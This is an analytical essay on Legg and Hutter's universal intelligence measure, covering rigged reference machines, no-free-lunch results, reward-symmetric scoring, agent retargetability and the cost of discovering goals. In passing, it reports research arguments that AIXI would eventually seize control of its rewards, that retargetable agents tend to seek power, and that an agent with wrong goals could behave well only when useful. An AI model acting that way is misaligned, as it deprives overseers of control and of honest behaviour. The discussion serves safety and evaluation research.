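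Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of binary digits, with a reward for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ gets only every third digit right, an AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ does no better, which is worse than random guessing.

The dogmatic prior yields a version of AIXI that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary measure. The derivation starts with the agent that has the lowest possible score. A program can store that agent's early actions in a table, and discounting makes its later actions almost irrelevant to the score, so some computable policy scores nearly as badly. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy imitates it and gets nearly the same score.

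One can also keep AIXI fixed and rig the measure. Leike and Hutter define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

A dogmatic measure has the opposite effect. With a suitable reference machine, it can bring any computable policy $\pi$, even one that does nothing, close to the maximum score. The best agent under such a measure imitates $\pi$ for as long as the rewards matter, so $\pi$ scores almost as well.

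These results hold even in ordinary worlds. The environment that sends AIXI to hell can give it any observations, including those of two fair coins, because only the rewards depend on the first action. It can therefore be an ordinary world with the goal of not taking AIXI's first action.

The same is nearly true of $\nu$. Leike and Hutter's version also freezes the observations once the agent departs from $\pi$, but their argument uses only the zero rewards, so the world could keep producing observations as it otherwise would. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep the usual dynamics and give most of the weight to the goal "do what $\pi$ would do".

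Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, which applies to agents with a finite lifetime, changes how the world responds to the agent as well as what earns reward. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they take effect, so every policy does equally well.

### What if every goal counted equally?

Using equal weights to prevent this kind of rigging would give every agent the same score in a finite version of the measure. Hibbard shows this by adapting the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

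In Hibbard's version, an environment is a table that lists the next state, the observation and the reward for each state of the world and each action. All tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and Hibbard allows only environments that never return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

The proof compares tables that differ only in the reward for one combination of state and action. An agent behaves identically in all of them until it reaches that combination, which it does at most once. Each possible reward is therefore equally common there, whatever the agent has done before.

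In a game with two moves, the agent goes left or right from the starting point, arrives in one of two rooms, and goes left or right again. If each of the six combinations of place and move gives a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 64 possible goals. Any first move earns a 1 under 32 of them, and any second move then earns a 1 under 16 of those 32, so the agent cannot use the first reward to predict the second.

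Hibbard's proof changes only the rewards, so it also works for a single world that the agent knows perfectly, such as this game. Under his conditions, counting all goals equally is enough to make all agents equal, however one weights the worlds.

The rule against returning to a state is essential. Suppose the agent faces the same two buttons in every round, and each button either always gives 0 or always gives 1. An agent that keeps pressing a button that gives 1 and switches away from one that gives 0 will eventually average $\tfrac34$ per round over the four possible goals. An agent that always presses the same button averages $\tfrac12$.

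Hibbard defends the rule by arguing from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe never returns to exactly the same state. Legg and Hutter's framework leads more directly to the same result. Goals in it can depend on entire histories, and no history repeats, because each step makes it longer. If every way of assigning rewards to histories up to some fixed length counted equally, all agents would score the same even with the two buttons.

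Legg and Hutter answered an earlier no-free-lunch objection by noting that such theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. The answer is correct, but it means their measure can rank agents only because it favours some goals over others. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. For goals, that means favouring those with some regularity, such as goals that reward the same thing tomorrow as today. Weighting by simplicity is one of many ways to do this.

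### Can a better reference machine solve the problem?

One reply is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity, and they expect that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) provides a little evidence for this, using a practical test based on BF, a very small programming language. BF was the first and only reference machine the researchers tried. It gave sensible results, which they call "one data point", and minor modifications did not change those results qualitatively.

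A stricter version of the reply limits the length of translations between machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that an acceptable machine have a short interpreter for some standard machine, and vice versa. This would exclude machines that have very short programs for bizarre environments.

But a limit on translations would not exclude every dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, which is 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. For the standard machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the extra bits include the length of a program for the policy $\pi$, which is very short if $\pi$ is "do nothing". The limit therefore works best against dogmatism about complicated policies. Leike and Hutter also object that the limit leaves open the choice of the standard machine.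 They report that Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but no stable set of weights exists.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that all universal machines can run the same programs and differ only in how they encode them. This helps a little in discussing which machine to choose, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. For goals, the question becomes which concepts should have short names. A language with a word for "checkmate" gives more weight to chess than one in which the rules must be spelled out.

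Symmetry requirements also narrow the choice of reference machine. The machines that Alexander and Hutter built to treat reward-reversed twins equally also give every reward-ignoring agent a score of 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that two ways for a measure to treat reward and punishment symmetrically are equivalent, although one looks stricter. This result helps in the search for desirable properties of reference machines.

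Symmetry prevents a measure from favouring a goal over its exact opposite, but it does not settle how much either counts relative to other goals. Adding Alexander and Hutter's POS and NEG keywords to Hibbard's rigged machine would give the favoured environment and its opposite almost half the weight each.

### Choosing the goals openly

Alexander accepts the dependence and makes it explicit. To decide which of two agents is more intelligent, he has each environment vote for the one that earns more reward in it. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. Different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, and Alexander considers this an advantage because they may measure different kinds of intelligence. He argues that a definition that has to depend on arbitrary choices should leave them open as parameters.

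This is more candid than choosing a reference machine and calling the result universal, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of avoiding free parameters. They dropped discounting for that reason, although the choice of reference machine is also a free parameter.

Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting tasks to those of "current and future human interest". One way to do this is to exclude all other tasks, but they warn that this would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. The other is to keep every task but give more weight to those that interest people, for example by choosing a different reference machine. They note that restricting the range of environments involves strong assumptions, at least implicitly.

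Of all the replies, this one comes closest to answering which goals should count. It requires someone to decide whose interests matter and to guess what people will want in future. Both are hard, but people can debate them without understanding Turing machines.

### Does Occam's razor apply to goals?

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, which they illustrate with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "add 2 each time" gives 10 as the next number, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People prefer 10, and intelligence tests count it as correct.

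In another example, Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to a reward rule. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. After twelve rounds the player has good reason to keep saying yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, even though the player will be shot for it.

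The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject this use of the razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first released in 2025. They object that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They think science suggests that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when elementary particles form galaxies and individual people form nations. They accept that simplicity can matter in machine learning for practical reasons, but those reasons don't imply that the truth is simple.

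The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the vagueness lies in that choice. The objection about foundations is harder to answer, and it is stronger for goals than for worlds. An agent working out what earns reward needs some initial expectations, and it may do well to try simple rules first. But someone scoring agents also has to decide how much success at each goal matters, and simplicity is a poor guide to that. Keeping a hospital's patients alive matters more than keeping a light on, even though it is much harder to specify.

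Hibbard has a related doubt about giving shorter programs more weight. There is a case for preferring short programs when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations, because the program is then an answer. But the intelligence measure uses programs as questions, and longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard kept this point in the version published in 2009, although the reviewers had discouraged it. He also recognised that the weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if they approach zero as complexity increases. He proposes writing environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with limits on their length, so that the tasks resemble the physical world more closely.

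### What would separating goals fix?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task as an environment paired with a separate function that scores what happens in it, and an agent's generality as its average performance over an explicit distribution of tasks. Majumdar nevertheless concludes that every notion of general intelligence depends on that distribution, and argues that even a tiny change to it can mean an agent no longer counts as generally intelligent.

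The result about tiny changes applies to agents that must pass a threshold, and an average is more stable. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01. The rigged machines have such large effects because they move at least half the weight.

Most of these problems would therefore remain if goals had their own distribution. Someone could still give most of the weight to the goal "do what $\pi$ would do". Equal weights would still give all agents the same score under Hibbard's conditions, because his proof depends only on the rewards.

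Folding makes the problem harder to see and to correct. A measure without folding, of the general kind that Ben Goertzel has proposed, could have the form

$$\sum_d 2^{-K(d)} \sum_g p(g \mid d)\, V_{\mu_{d,g}}^{\pi},$$

where $p(g \mid d)$ is the weight of each goal in a given world. Someone has to write $p$ down, so other people can see how much patient care counts compared with keeping a light on. They can also change that ratio without changing the weight of any world. In the folded measure, giving more weight to one environment also gives more weight to the world it contains. The separation would also allow different justifications, with Occam's razor for worlds and human interest for goals.

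The worlds would still need a reference machine, and someone could choose one that favours a world where AIXI's first action locks it in a room forever. But the harm to AIXI's score would depend on how much weight $p$ gives to goals that require leaving the room.

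## Does a high score show that an agent can be given new goals?

Only a very high score shows that an agent can be given new goals, and only if those goals come as rewards. An agent that scores high enough must change what it does when its rewards change, but an agent can get a moderate score while pursuing the same goal in every environment. No score shows that an agent will do what someone tells it to, because following instructions and following rewards are separate abilities.

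### What does it mean to retarget an agent?

An agent is retargetable if changing only its goal input changes what it achieves. Write $S_g(x, d)$ for the agent's expected success at goal $g$ in world $d$ when its goal input is $x$. One can retarget the agent from $g$ to $g'$ in that world if there are two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, such that

$$S_g(x, d) > S_{g'}(x, d) \quad \text{and} \quad S_g(x', d) < S_{g'}(x', d).$$

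Giving an agent a new goal means changing only its goal input. If the rest of the agent could change too, replacing a chess program with a driving program would count as giving it a new goal. The goal input could be a stream of rewards, a sentence or a number in the agent's memory. Retargetability comes in degrees, since some agents accept more goals than others.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a similar definition for a different purpose. They wanted to show that a flexible decision-maker will stay alive and keep its options open under most of its possible settings. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Let $A$ contain the ghost and $B$ the two fruits, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability of ending in $A$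 when the decision-maker's setting is $\theta$. The decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single reshuffling $\phi$ of the setting reverses every decision in favour of $A$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < f(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

For instance, an agent that values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 will choose to die. If someone swaps the values of the ghost and the cherry, it eats the cherry instead. The same swap makes every agent of this kind that values the ghost most eat the cherry.

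An agent that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets this definition. It never favours the ghost over the fruits, so there is no decision to reverse, and Turner and Tadepalli call it trivially retargetable. An agent that always picks the ghost, which they call stubborn, does not meet the definition. Under the definition with $S_g$, neither agent is retargetable, because no input affects what either one does. This second definition is stricter and more useful to someone who wants to control an agent.

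Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the training process, not of the trained agent. People choose the rewards before training, and the agent may not be retargetable afterwards. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a training method that explores several rooms can produce an agent that stays in the first room for a key or one that leaves to find a sword, depending on which item earns more reward. DQN, a well-known method from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to produce an agent that leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards will produce one that goes to the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If they are right, ability and retargetability will tend to rise together because of how training methods work, not because of the formula.

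In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) want a system with two separate properties. It can solve any solvable task, and people can steer it towards a particular task by giving it some form of input. They argue that an agent that maximises reward has both properties as long as solving the intended task brings more reward than anything else it could do. This condition fails if the agent can seize control of its rewards. They conclude that AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks" because it eventually seizes that control.

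Cohen and colleagues' design, BoMAI, is an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward it receives before the operator opens the door. They prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor would. That proof doesn't depend on the details of the room, but their argument that BoMAI would keep working on its task does. So their case that BoMAI is capable rests on different features of the design from their case that it can be steered.

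In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) uses "retargetable" to describe a component of an agent that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Route-finding software works like this, as it accepts any start and destination on its map. The component can also call itself on smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the way to Seattle. An agent with such a component need not be retargetable as a whole, because the rest of the agent could always pass the component the same final goal.

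### Rewards, instructions and edits

People can try to change an agent's goal by changing its rewards, by telling it the new goal or by editing its internal workings. Legg and Hutter's measure directly tests only the first. An instruction can appear among the agent's observations, but it affects the score only through the rewards that go with it. An edit produces a new rule for choosing actions, which the formula treats as a different agent with its own score.

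Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent that receives its goal in words. They gave the OpenAI language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but swapping the start and the goal, rotating the maze, or reflecting it made no statistically significant difference to its performance.

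But things other than the stated goal also influenced the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards it. All these tests also used one kind of goal, reaching a marked square, so they show that the model can go to different places but not that it would take on very different tasks.

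Wentworth proposed retargeting an AI by editing its internals in an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal depends on an advanced AI developing a general search process and an internal concept of something people want, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and connect them so that the search aims at that concept. Wentworth acknowledges that either might not develop, and that someone would still have to pick the right target.

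*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a small test of this idea. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The researcher trained simple classifiers to predict candidate goals from the network's activity, but classifiers given the game's raw observations did just as well. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the first classifiers had learned did not change what the agent pursued.

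Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and then moved a small share of the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. But each goal had its own set of weights, and there was no single place to put in a new goal. Finding the weights also required retraining by reward.

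Legg and Hutter say they would not mind if a high-scoring agent turned out to be a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers. Such a table could accept new goals through rewards, which are part of the history it looks up, but not through changes to its search process, because it has none.

### Three agents with the same score

Suppose the worlds are four buildings, each with a red, a blue, a green and a yellow room, and the goal is to spend the day in the room of one particular colour. Pairing each building with each colour gives 16 environments, each with a weight of 1/16. An agent earns a total reward of 1 for a whole day in the right room and nothing for time spent elsewhere. It can learn the right colour only from its rewards. For simplicity, this example ignores the time it takes to try the rooms.

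| Building | Expert on one building | Agent that always goes to red | Agent with scattered successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, blue, green, yellow | Red | Red, green |
| 2 | None | Red | None |
| 3 | None | Red | Yellow |
| 4 | None | Red | Blue |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The entries show which goals each agent achieves. The expert on building 1 has goal breadth, since it goes to whichever room earns the reward, but it gets lost in every other building. The agent that always goes to red has environment breadth, since it can find its way around all four buildings, but it won't go to a blue room even when that earns the reward. The last agent has a little of both. Each agent succeeds in 4 of the 16 environments, so all three get the same score.

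An agent that scores above 4/16, or 0.25, must respond to reward in at least one building. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way whichever colour earns the reward, so it can collect at most 1 in total across the four goals in each building, or 4 out of 16 overall. To be sure that an agent responds to reward in all four buildings, we would need a score above 13/16, or about 0.81, because an agent could succeed at all 12 goals in three buildings and still always go to red in the fourth.

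These thresholds depend on the weights. If the red goal had 85% of the weight in every building, the agent that always goes to red would score 0.85. Weighting by simplicity can produce such imbalances. Nobody can calculate the threshold for universal intelligence, because nobody can compute its weights.

The thresholds also depend on the agent being unable to satisfy two goals at once. If the goals were to water the plants and to turn on the lights, an agent that did both every day would succeed at both without responding to a reward.

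### Reversing every reward

Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of the measure, with rewards from −1 to 1 and equal weight for reward-reversed twins, deals with fixed routines of this kind. The reversed version $\bar\pi$ of an agent $\pi$ acts as $\pi$ would if every past reward had the opposite sign:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid \bar h).$$

Alexander and Hutter prove that the two agents have opposite scores. The proof begins by comparing $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ with $\bar\pi$ in the twin $\bar\mu$. The probability that the first pair produces a given history equals the probability that the second pair produces the same history with its rewards reversed. This is true before anything has happened, and each new action, observation or reward preserves it, because the reversed agent and the twin both undo the reversal before they respond. The expected total rewards are therefore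 opposite. Exchanging $\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ in this result gives

$$V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi}.$$

The rest is a calculation with the weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\bar\mu)}\, V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

The third step holds because the reference machine is symmetric, which makes $K(\mu) = K(\bar\mu)$. The last step holds because every environment in the class is the twin of exactly one member, possibly itself, so summing over the twins covers the same environments in a different order. The order doesn't affect the total because the sum converges absolutely.

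Now suppose that $\pi$ ignores rewards. Reversing past rewards doesn't change what it does, so $\bar\pi$ and $\pi$ are the same agent. Its score equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

Each of the 16 environments in the four buildings now has a second version, in which a day in the chosen room earns −1 instead of 1. This makes 32 environments, each with a weight of 1/32.

| Agent | Total reward in the originals | Total reward in the twins | Score |
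|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to red | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Goes to red unless that costs reward | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Expert on one building, avoids costly rooms | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Scattered successes, avoids costly rooms | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |

The agent that always goes to red loses in the twins everything it gained in the originals. The others leave a room where they lose reward, so they keep 4/32, or 0.125. They are still tied, even though the expert can pursue any of four goals in its building and the agent in the second row can pursue only one. Rewards can make that agent stop going to the red room, but they can't make it go to the blue one. An agent must therefore respond to reward to get a positive score, but it only needs to respond a little.

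### A score of zero

Alexander and Hutter defend the corollary as a way of cancelling luck. An agent that blindly repeats one action may happen to earn rewards in some environment, and it then loses as much in the twin. But skill also cancels if the agent ignores its rewards. Finding the red room in any building takes some ability, and an agent with a fixed goal could have far more. It could build power stations and outwit people in pursuit of its goal, but if it ignored its rewards, it would get the same score as an agent that does nothing.

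This would be a serious omission for anyone who used the score to judge how dangerous an agent is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its goals and warns that capable pursuit of a wrong goal may be worse than a failure of capability. An incapable agent does little, while a capable one can bring about very bad outcomes. A score of 0 on the symmetric measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

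An agent that carries out written instructions perfectly but ignores its rewards can also score 0, even though people could give it new goals by changing the instruction. For every environment that rewards following the instruction, there is an otherwise identical one with the opposite rewards. The agent obeys in both, so its rewards cancel. Route-finding software gets 0 for the same reason, although Wentworth uses it as an example of retargetability.

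A high score doesn't rule out a fixed goal either, since an agent may collect rewards as a means to something else. An employee who wants to open a restaurant can work diligently at a bank for years to save the money. Arghal and colleagues similarly argue against judging an agent's goals by behaviour alone, because a system with the wrong goals could behave well whenever that was useful to it. So they also examined the model's internal activity, from which they could recover a rough map of the maze showing where the model and its goal were. Legg and Hutter's measure uses only behaviour, so two agents that acted identically for different reasons would get the same score.

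### Would the absolute value help?

Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the sign of the score by using $|\Upsilon(\pi)|$. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers, and presumably meant to get them wrong. Likewise, an agent that consistently collects punishments may be as capable as one that collects rewards. Leike and Hutter make the same point about their version of the measure. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns one kind of agent into the other.

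Alexander and Hutter do not choose between the two measures. They see the original as measuring performance and the absolute value as measuring how consistently an agent drives its reward to an extreme, whether high or low. They say the absolute value fits better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

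However, the absolute value allows for only two goals, getting as much reward as possible or as little as possible. The agent that always goes to red has neither goal, and taking the absolute value leaves its score at 0. To give that agent credit, a measure would have to score it against its own goal.

The absolute value of the score can also be low for agents that do care about reward. Alexander and colleagues prove that if an agent picks one of several policies at random and keeps to it throughout an interaction, its score is the weighted average of those policies' scores. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then acts as an excellent reward maximiser if it lands heads and as the reversed version of that maximiser if it lands tails. The two policies have opposite scores, so the agent's score is 0. Yet in every interaction the agent competently pursues either reward or punishment,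 and changing what earns reward changes what it does.

If people knew that an agent's score was negative, they could reverse its rewards and get useful work from it. But Alexander and Hutter show that, for at least one symmetric reference machine, no program can reliably determine the sign of the score from a description of the agent, even if the program may give a wrong answer or run forever when the score is 0. They construct the machine so that such a program could also determine whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this difficulty.

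### Why Deep Blue scores low

Deep Blue scores low because it excels only at chess, a complex environment that therefore has little weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is "too inflexible and narrow to have general intelligence".

The score doesn't show whether an inflexible agent lacks goal breadth, environment breadth or both. In a grid like the one above, Deep Blue would fill one entry, for one world and one goal. A new version that could also play chess to lose would have greater goal breadth, and one that could also win at draughts would have greater environment breadth. If the new entries had equal weight, either improvement would raise the score by the same amount.

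Deep Blue's low score under the original measure also depends on the weight given to chess. Alexander and Hutter note that one could measure chess ability by choosing a reference machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Deep Blue would then score well. Under the symmetric measure, it would score 0 regardless of that weight, because it chooses its moves from the position on the board and not from past rewards, so it would keep winning in the twin environment, where winning is punished.

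It is less clear whether people could retarget a chess program by editing it. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. It combines a search through possible moves, which people could point at another goal, with shortcuts that only help it judge who is winning. To make Stockfish have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, people would have to replace those shortcuts and recompute its endgame tables. The commenter expects the best systems for a given amount of computing power to be specialised in this way.

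Wentworth argues that shortcuts usually depend more on the world than on the goal. In a maze, for example, moves that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination are often worth trying first, whatever the destination is. General methods can also produce new shortcuts, such as by solving an easier version of a problem with fewer constraints. Another commenter accepts that many tasks favour specialised systems but replies that such systems would not be generally intelligent.

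That reply is somewhat persuasive for agents with very high universal intelligence, which can't rely entirely on shortcuts for one goal. But the score measures only what the agent achieves as it is, not how much of its skill would remain if someone edited its goal.

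## What does it cost to discover a goal instead of being told it?

Having to discover its goal can lose an agent almost none of its score or nearly all of it. The loss depends on how many attempts the agent gets, how often rewards arrive and whether it can recover from mistakes. Universal intelligence covers all these cases, because an agent under that measure has to work out its goal from rewards that already count towards its score, whereas a goal-conditioned agent has its goal before it acts.

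### A lock with a 10-bit code

Suppose a lock has a code of ten binary digits and gives a reward only for the right code, with no other feedback. There are 1,024 possible codes. An agent that knows the code needs one attempt. If all codes are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know it and never repeats a guess needs

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + 1024}{1024} = 512.5$$

attempts on average. If the lock allows only one attempt, that agent succeeds once in 1,024 times. The two agents may be equally good at operating locks, and differ only in ten bits of information.

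How much those ten bits affect the score depends on how the environment spreads its reward over time. Each of these locks respects the cap on total reward:

| Reward | Score of an agent that knows the code | Average score of an agent that has to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first correct entry, with no time limit | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for a correct entry, with one attempt allowed | 1 | 0.001 |
| $2^{-k}$ if the first correct entry comes on attempt $k$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
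| 1/10,000 for each correct entry in 10,000 attempts | 1 | 0.949 |
| 1/1,000,000 for each correct entry in 1,000,000 attempts | 1 | 0.9995 |

In the first row, searching for the code doesn't lower the score, because the measure has no discounting of its own. With the second and third locks, an agent that doesn't know the code scores almost as low as one that can't press the buttons.

The measure does not weight the 1,024 codes equally, and an agent that favours simplicity will try codes such as ten zeros early. But few codes are simple. Only 127 programs are shorter than 7 bits, so at most 127 of the codes can have descriptions that short.

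The search is slow because a wrong entry rules out only one of the 1,024 codes. The first attempt yields about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. If lights showed which digits were wrong, the agent would know the code after one attempt and never need more than two.

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses a general version of the lock to show why AIXI has no useful guarantee about how quickly it learns. Each of $N$ environments accepts one complex output and rejects all others. Whatever order an agent tries the outputs in, one of these environments makes it fail at least $N-1$ times, which is roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, that is more attempts than any real agent could make. By contrast, an agent that only has to predict a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, and Hutter can bound its extra losses in terms of $K(\mu)$ rather than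 $2^{K(\mu)}$.

### Goals that an agent can't safely search for

An agent facing a lock can at least keep guessing at random, but in larger worlds it may rarely reach a situation where a guess could earn a reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an agent moving at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner that holds the reward. Chess has a similar problem if only winning is rewarded. Hutter thinks an agent could learn the game this way in principle, but probably too slowly to be practical.

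Other goals allow only one attempt. Hutter describes two environments in which an agent's first action leads either to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, or to hell, where it gets none. The environments differ only in which of the two possible actions leads to heaven. An agent that knows which environment it is in can always get the maximum reward. An agent that doesn't know gets nothing in one of the two if it always chooses the same action, and half the maximum on average if it tosses a coin.

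Hutter suggests that it would be fairer to count this as one wrong decision than as the loss of all future reward, since the agent had too little information to choose well. He proposes calling an agent asymptotically optimal if its proportion of wrong decisions tends to zero. But universal intelligence adds up rewards, so the agent's score includes the full loss.

Exploration can also make the goal impossible to achieve. If the goal is to keep a roll of photographic film unexposed, an agent that opens the canister to see whether that earns a reward has already failed. In Legg and Hutter's game with the banknotes, where the thirteenth "yes" is fatal, a warning would save the player, but the player could not safely learn the same thing by experiment.

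Even when exploration is safe, an agent has to judge whether it is worth the effort. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, each with a fixed cost that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries one and finds that it costs 2. The other has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next round never tries it. Trying it costs an extra 0.5 on average but has a one in four chance of saving 1 in every later round. This is worthwhile only if more than two rounds remain afterwards, so an agent with a short life may do better on average if it doesn't look for a better way to earn reward.

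### Can the environment announce the goal?

One reply is that the measure already includes environments whose first observation states the goal, such as a lock that displays its code. Hutter makes a related point about his own pessimistic bound of $2^{K(\mu)}$. If an agent's early observations contain enough information about the environment, "in any form", what remains to be learned is simple, and the bound shrinks to a small constant.

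This reply works if the agent can interpret the announcement. "Enter the digits on the display" is a very short rule, so an agent that favours simplicity would try it early. The lock might instead require the digits in reverse order, with every 0 and 1 swapped, or both. An agent that considers these four rules needs at most four attempts, and 2.5 on average if the rules are equally likely and give different codes.

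But a display can contain all the information about the code and still be useless to an agent that can't interpret it. Suppose the manufacturer matches each of the 1,024 possible displays to a different code at random. A codebook listing every match takes about 8,770 bits. Without it, an agent that sees its first display still considers every code equally likely, so it needs 512.5 attempts on average, the same as with a blank display.

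Human languages are partly like this codebook, since nothing about the sound of "red" indicates a colour. A program can print "put the red block in the box" without containing any other English. To an agent that starts out knowing no English, the sentence and the reward rule look like two unrelated parts of the environment. Assuming they are unrelated may well be simpler than assuming a whole language that connects them.

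Every term in Legg and Hutter's sum also begins with an empty history, so an agent can't use a language it learned in one environment to read the announcement in another. But the agent can have the language built in, as a trained language model does, because the formula allows any rule for choosing actions. Genewein and colleagues note that a fair comparison with such a model would give AIXI the same training data before the test. AIXI could then learn English from that data.

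### Spreading the cost over a lifetime

An agent can also learn the language within a single environment that sets it many tasks. Suppose a building has many locks, each with its own code and a display that shows the code with some digits flipped. The flipped positions are the same on every lock, but the agent doesn't know which they are. There are 1,024 possible patterns of flips, so if all are equally likely, the first lock takes 512.5 attempts on average. The agent can then find the pattern by comparing that lock's code with its display, and every later lock takes one attempt.

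| Locks in the agent's lifetime | Average attempts per lock with flipped displays | Average attempts per lock with blank displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 512.5 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 512.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 512.5 |

The saving depends on the language having a pattern. With the manufacturer's random codebook, opening one lock would reveal almost nothing about a lock with a different display.

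An agent needs more announcements to infer a richer language. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe a language, and knowing the language saves 50 bits in describing each announced goal. After 200 announcements, the explanation that includes the language becomes shorter than the one without it, so an agent that favours simplicity has good reason to believe that the sentences mean something.

Announcements can also take the form of examples. Hutter compares two ways of teaching an agent a rule, such as which moves are sensible in chess. The first is to ask questions and reward correct answers. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, so a rule of 1,000 bits takes at least about 1,000 rewards. The second is to show the agent example games. The agent can learn the rule by finding a compact description of what it sees, and needs rewards only to learn that it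 should apply the rule when choosing moves. Hutter argues informally that learning to apply the rule takes a small, constant amount of reward information, however complex the rule is.

Both methods assume that someone wants the agent to succeed. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey of communication research, describes theoretical work showing that two parties can achieve a goal without necessarily sharing a language if they are "sufficiently helpful" to each other and certain technical conditions hold. Legg and Hutter's class of environments doesn't require helpfulness, and the meaning of an environment's announcements can change halfway through.

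### What does it cost to prepare for every goal?

An agent could learn its world well enough to pursue any goal it might later receive, instead of searching for one goal. Jin and colleagues study this approach, called reward-free exploration. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed, and must produce a nearly optimal policy without further exploration.

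Their world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and it restarts after each episode of $H$ steps. The agent's policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected reward. To learn the world, Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets temporary goals, each to reach a particular state at a particular step. It learns policies for reaching them, then runs a random mix of those policies to gather data on what each action does. It can ignore states that every policy would rarely reach, since they contribute very little to expected reward.

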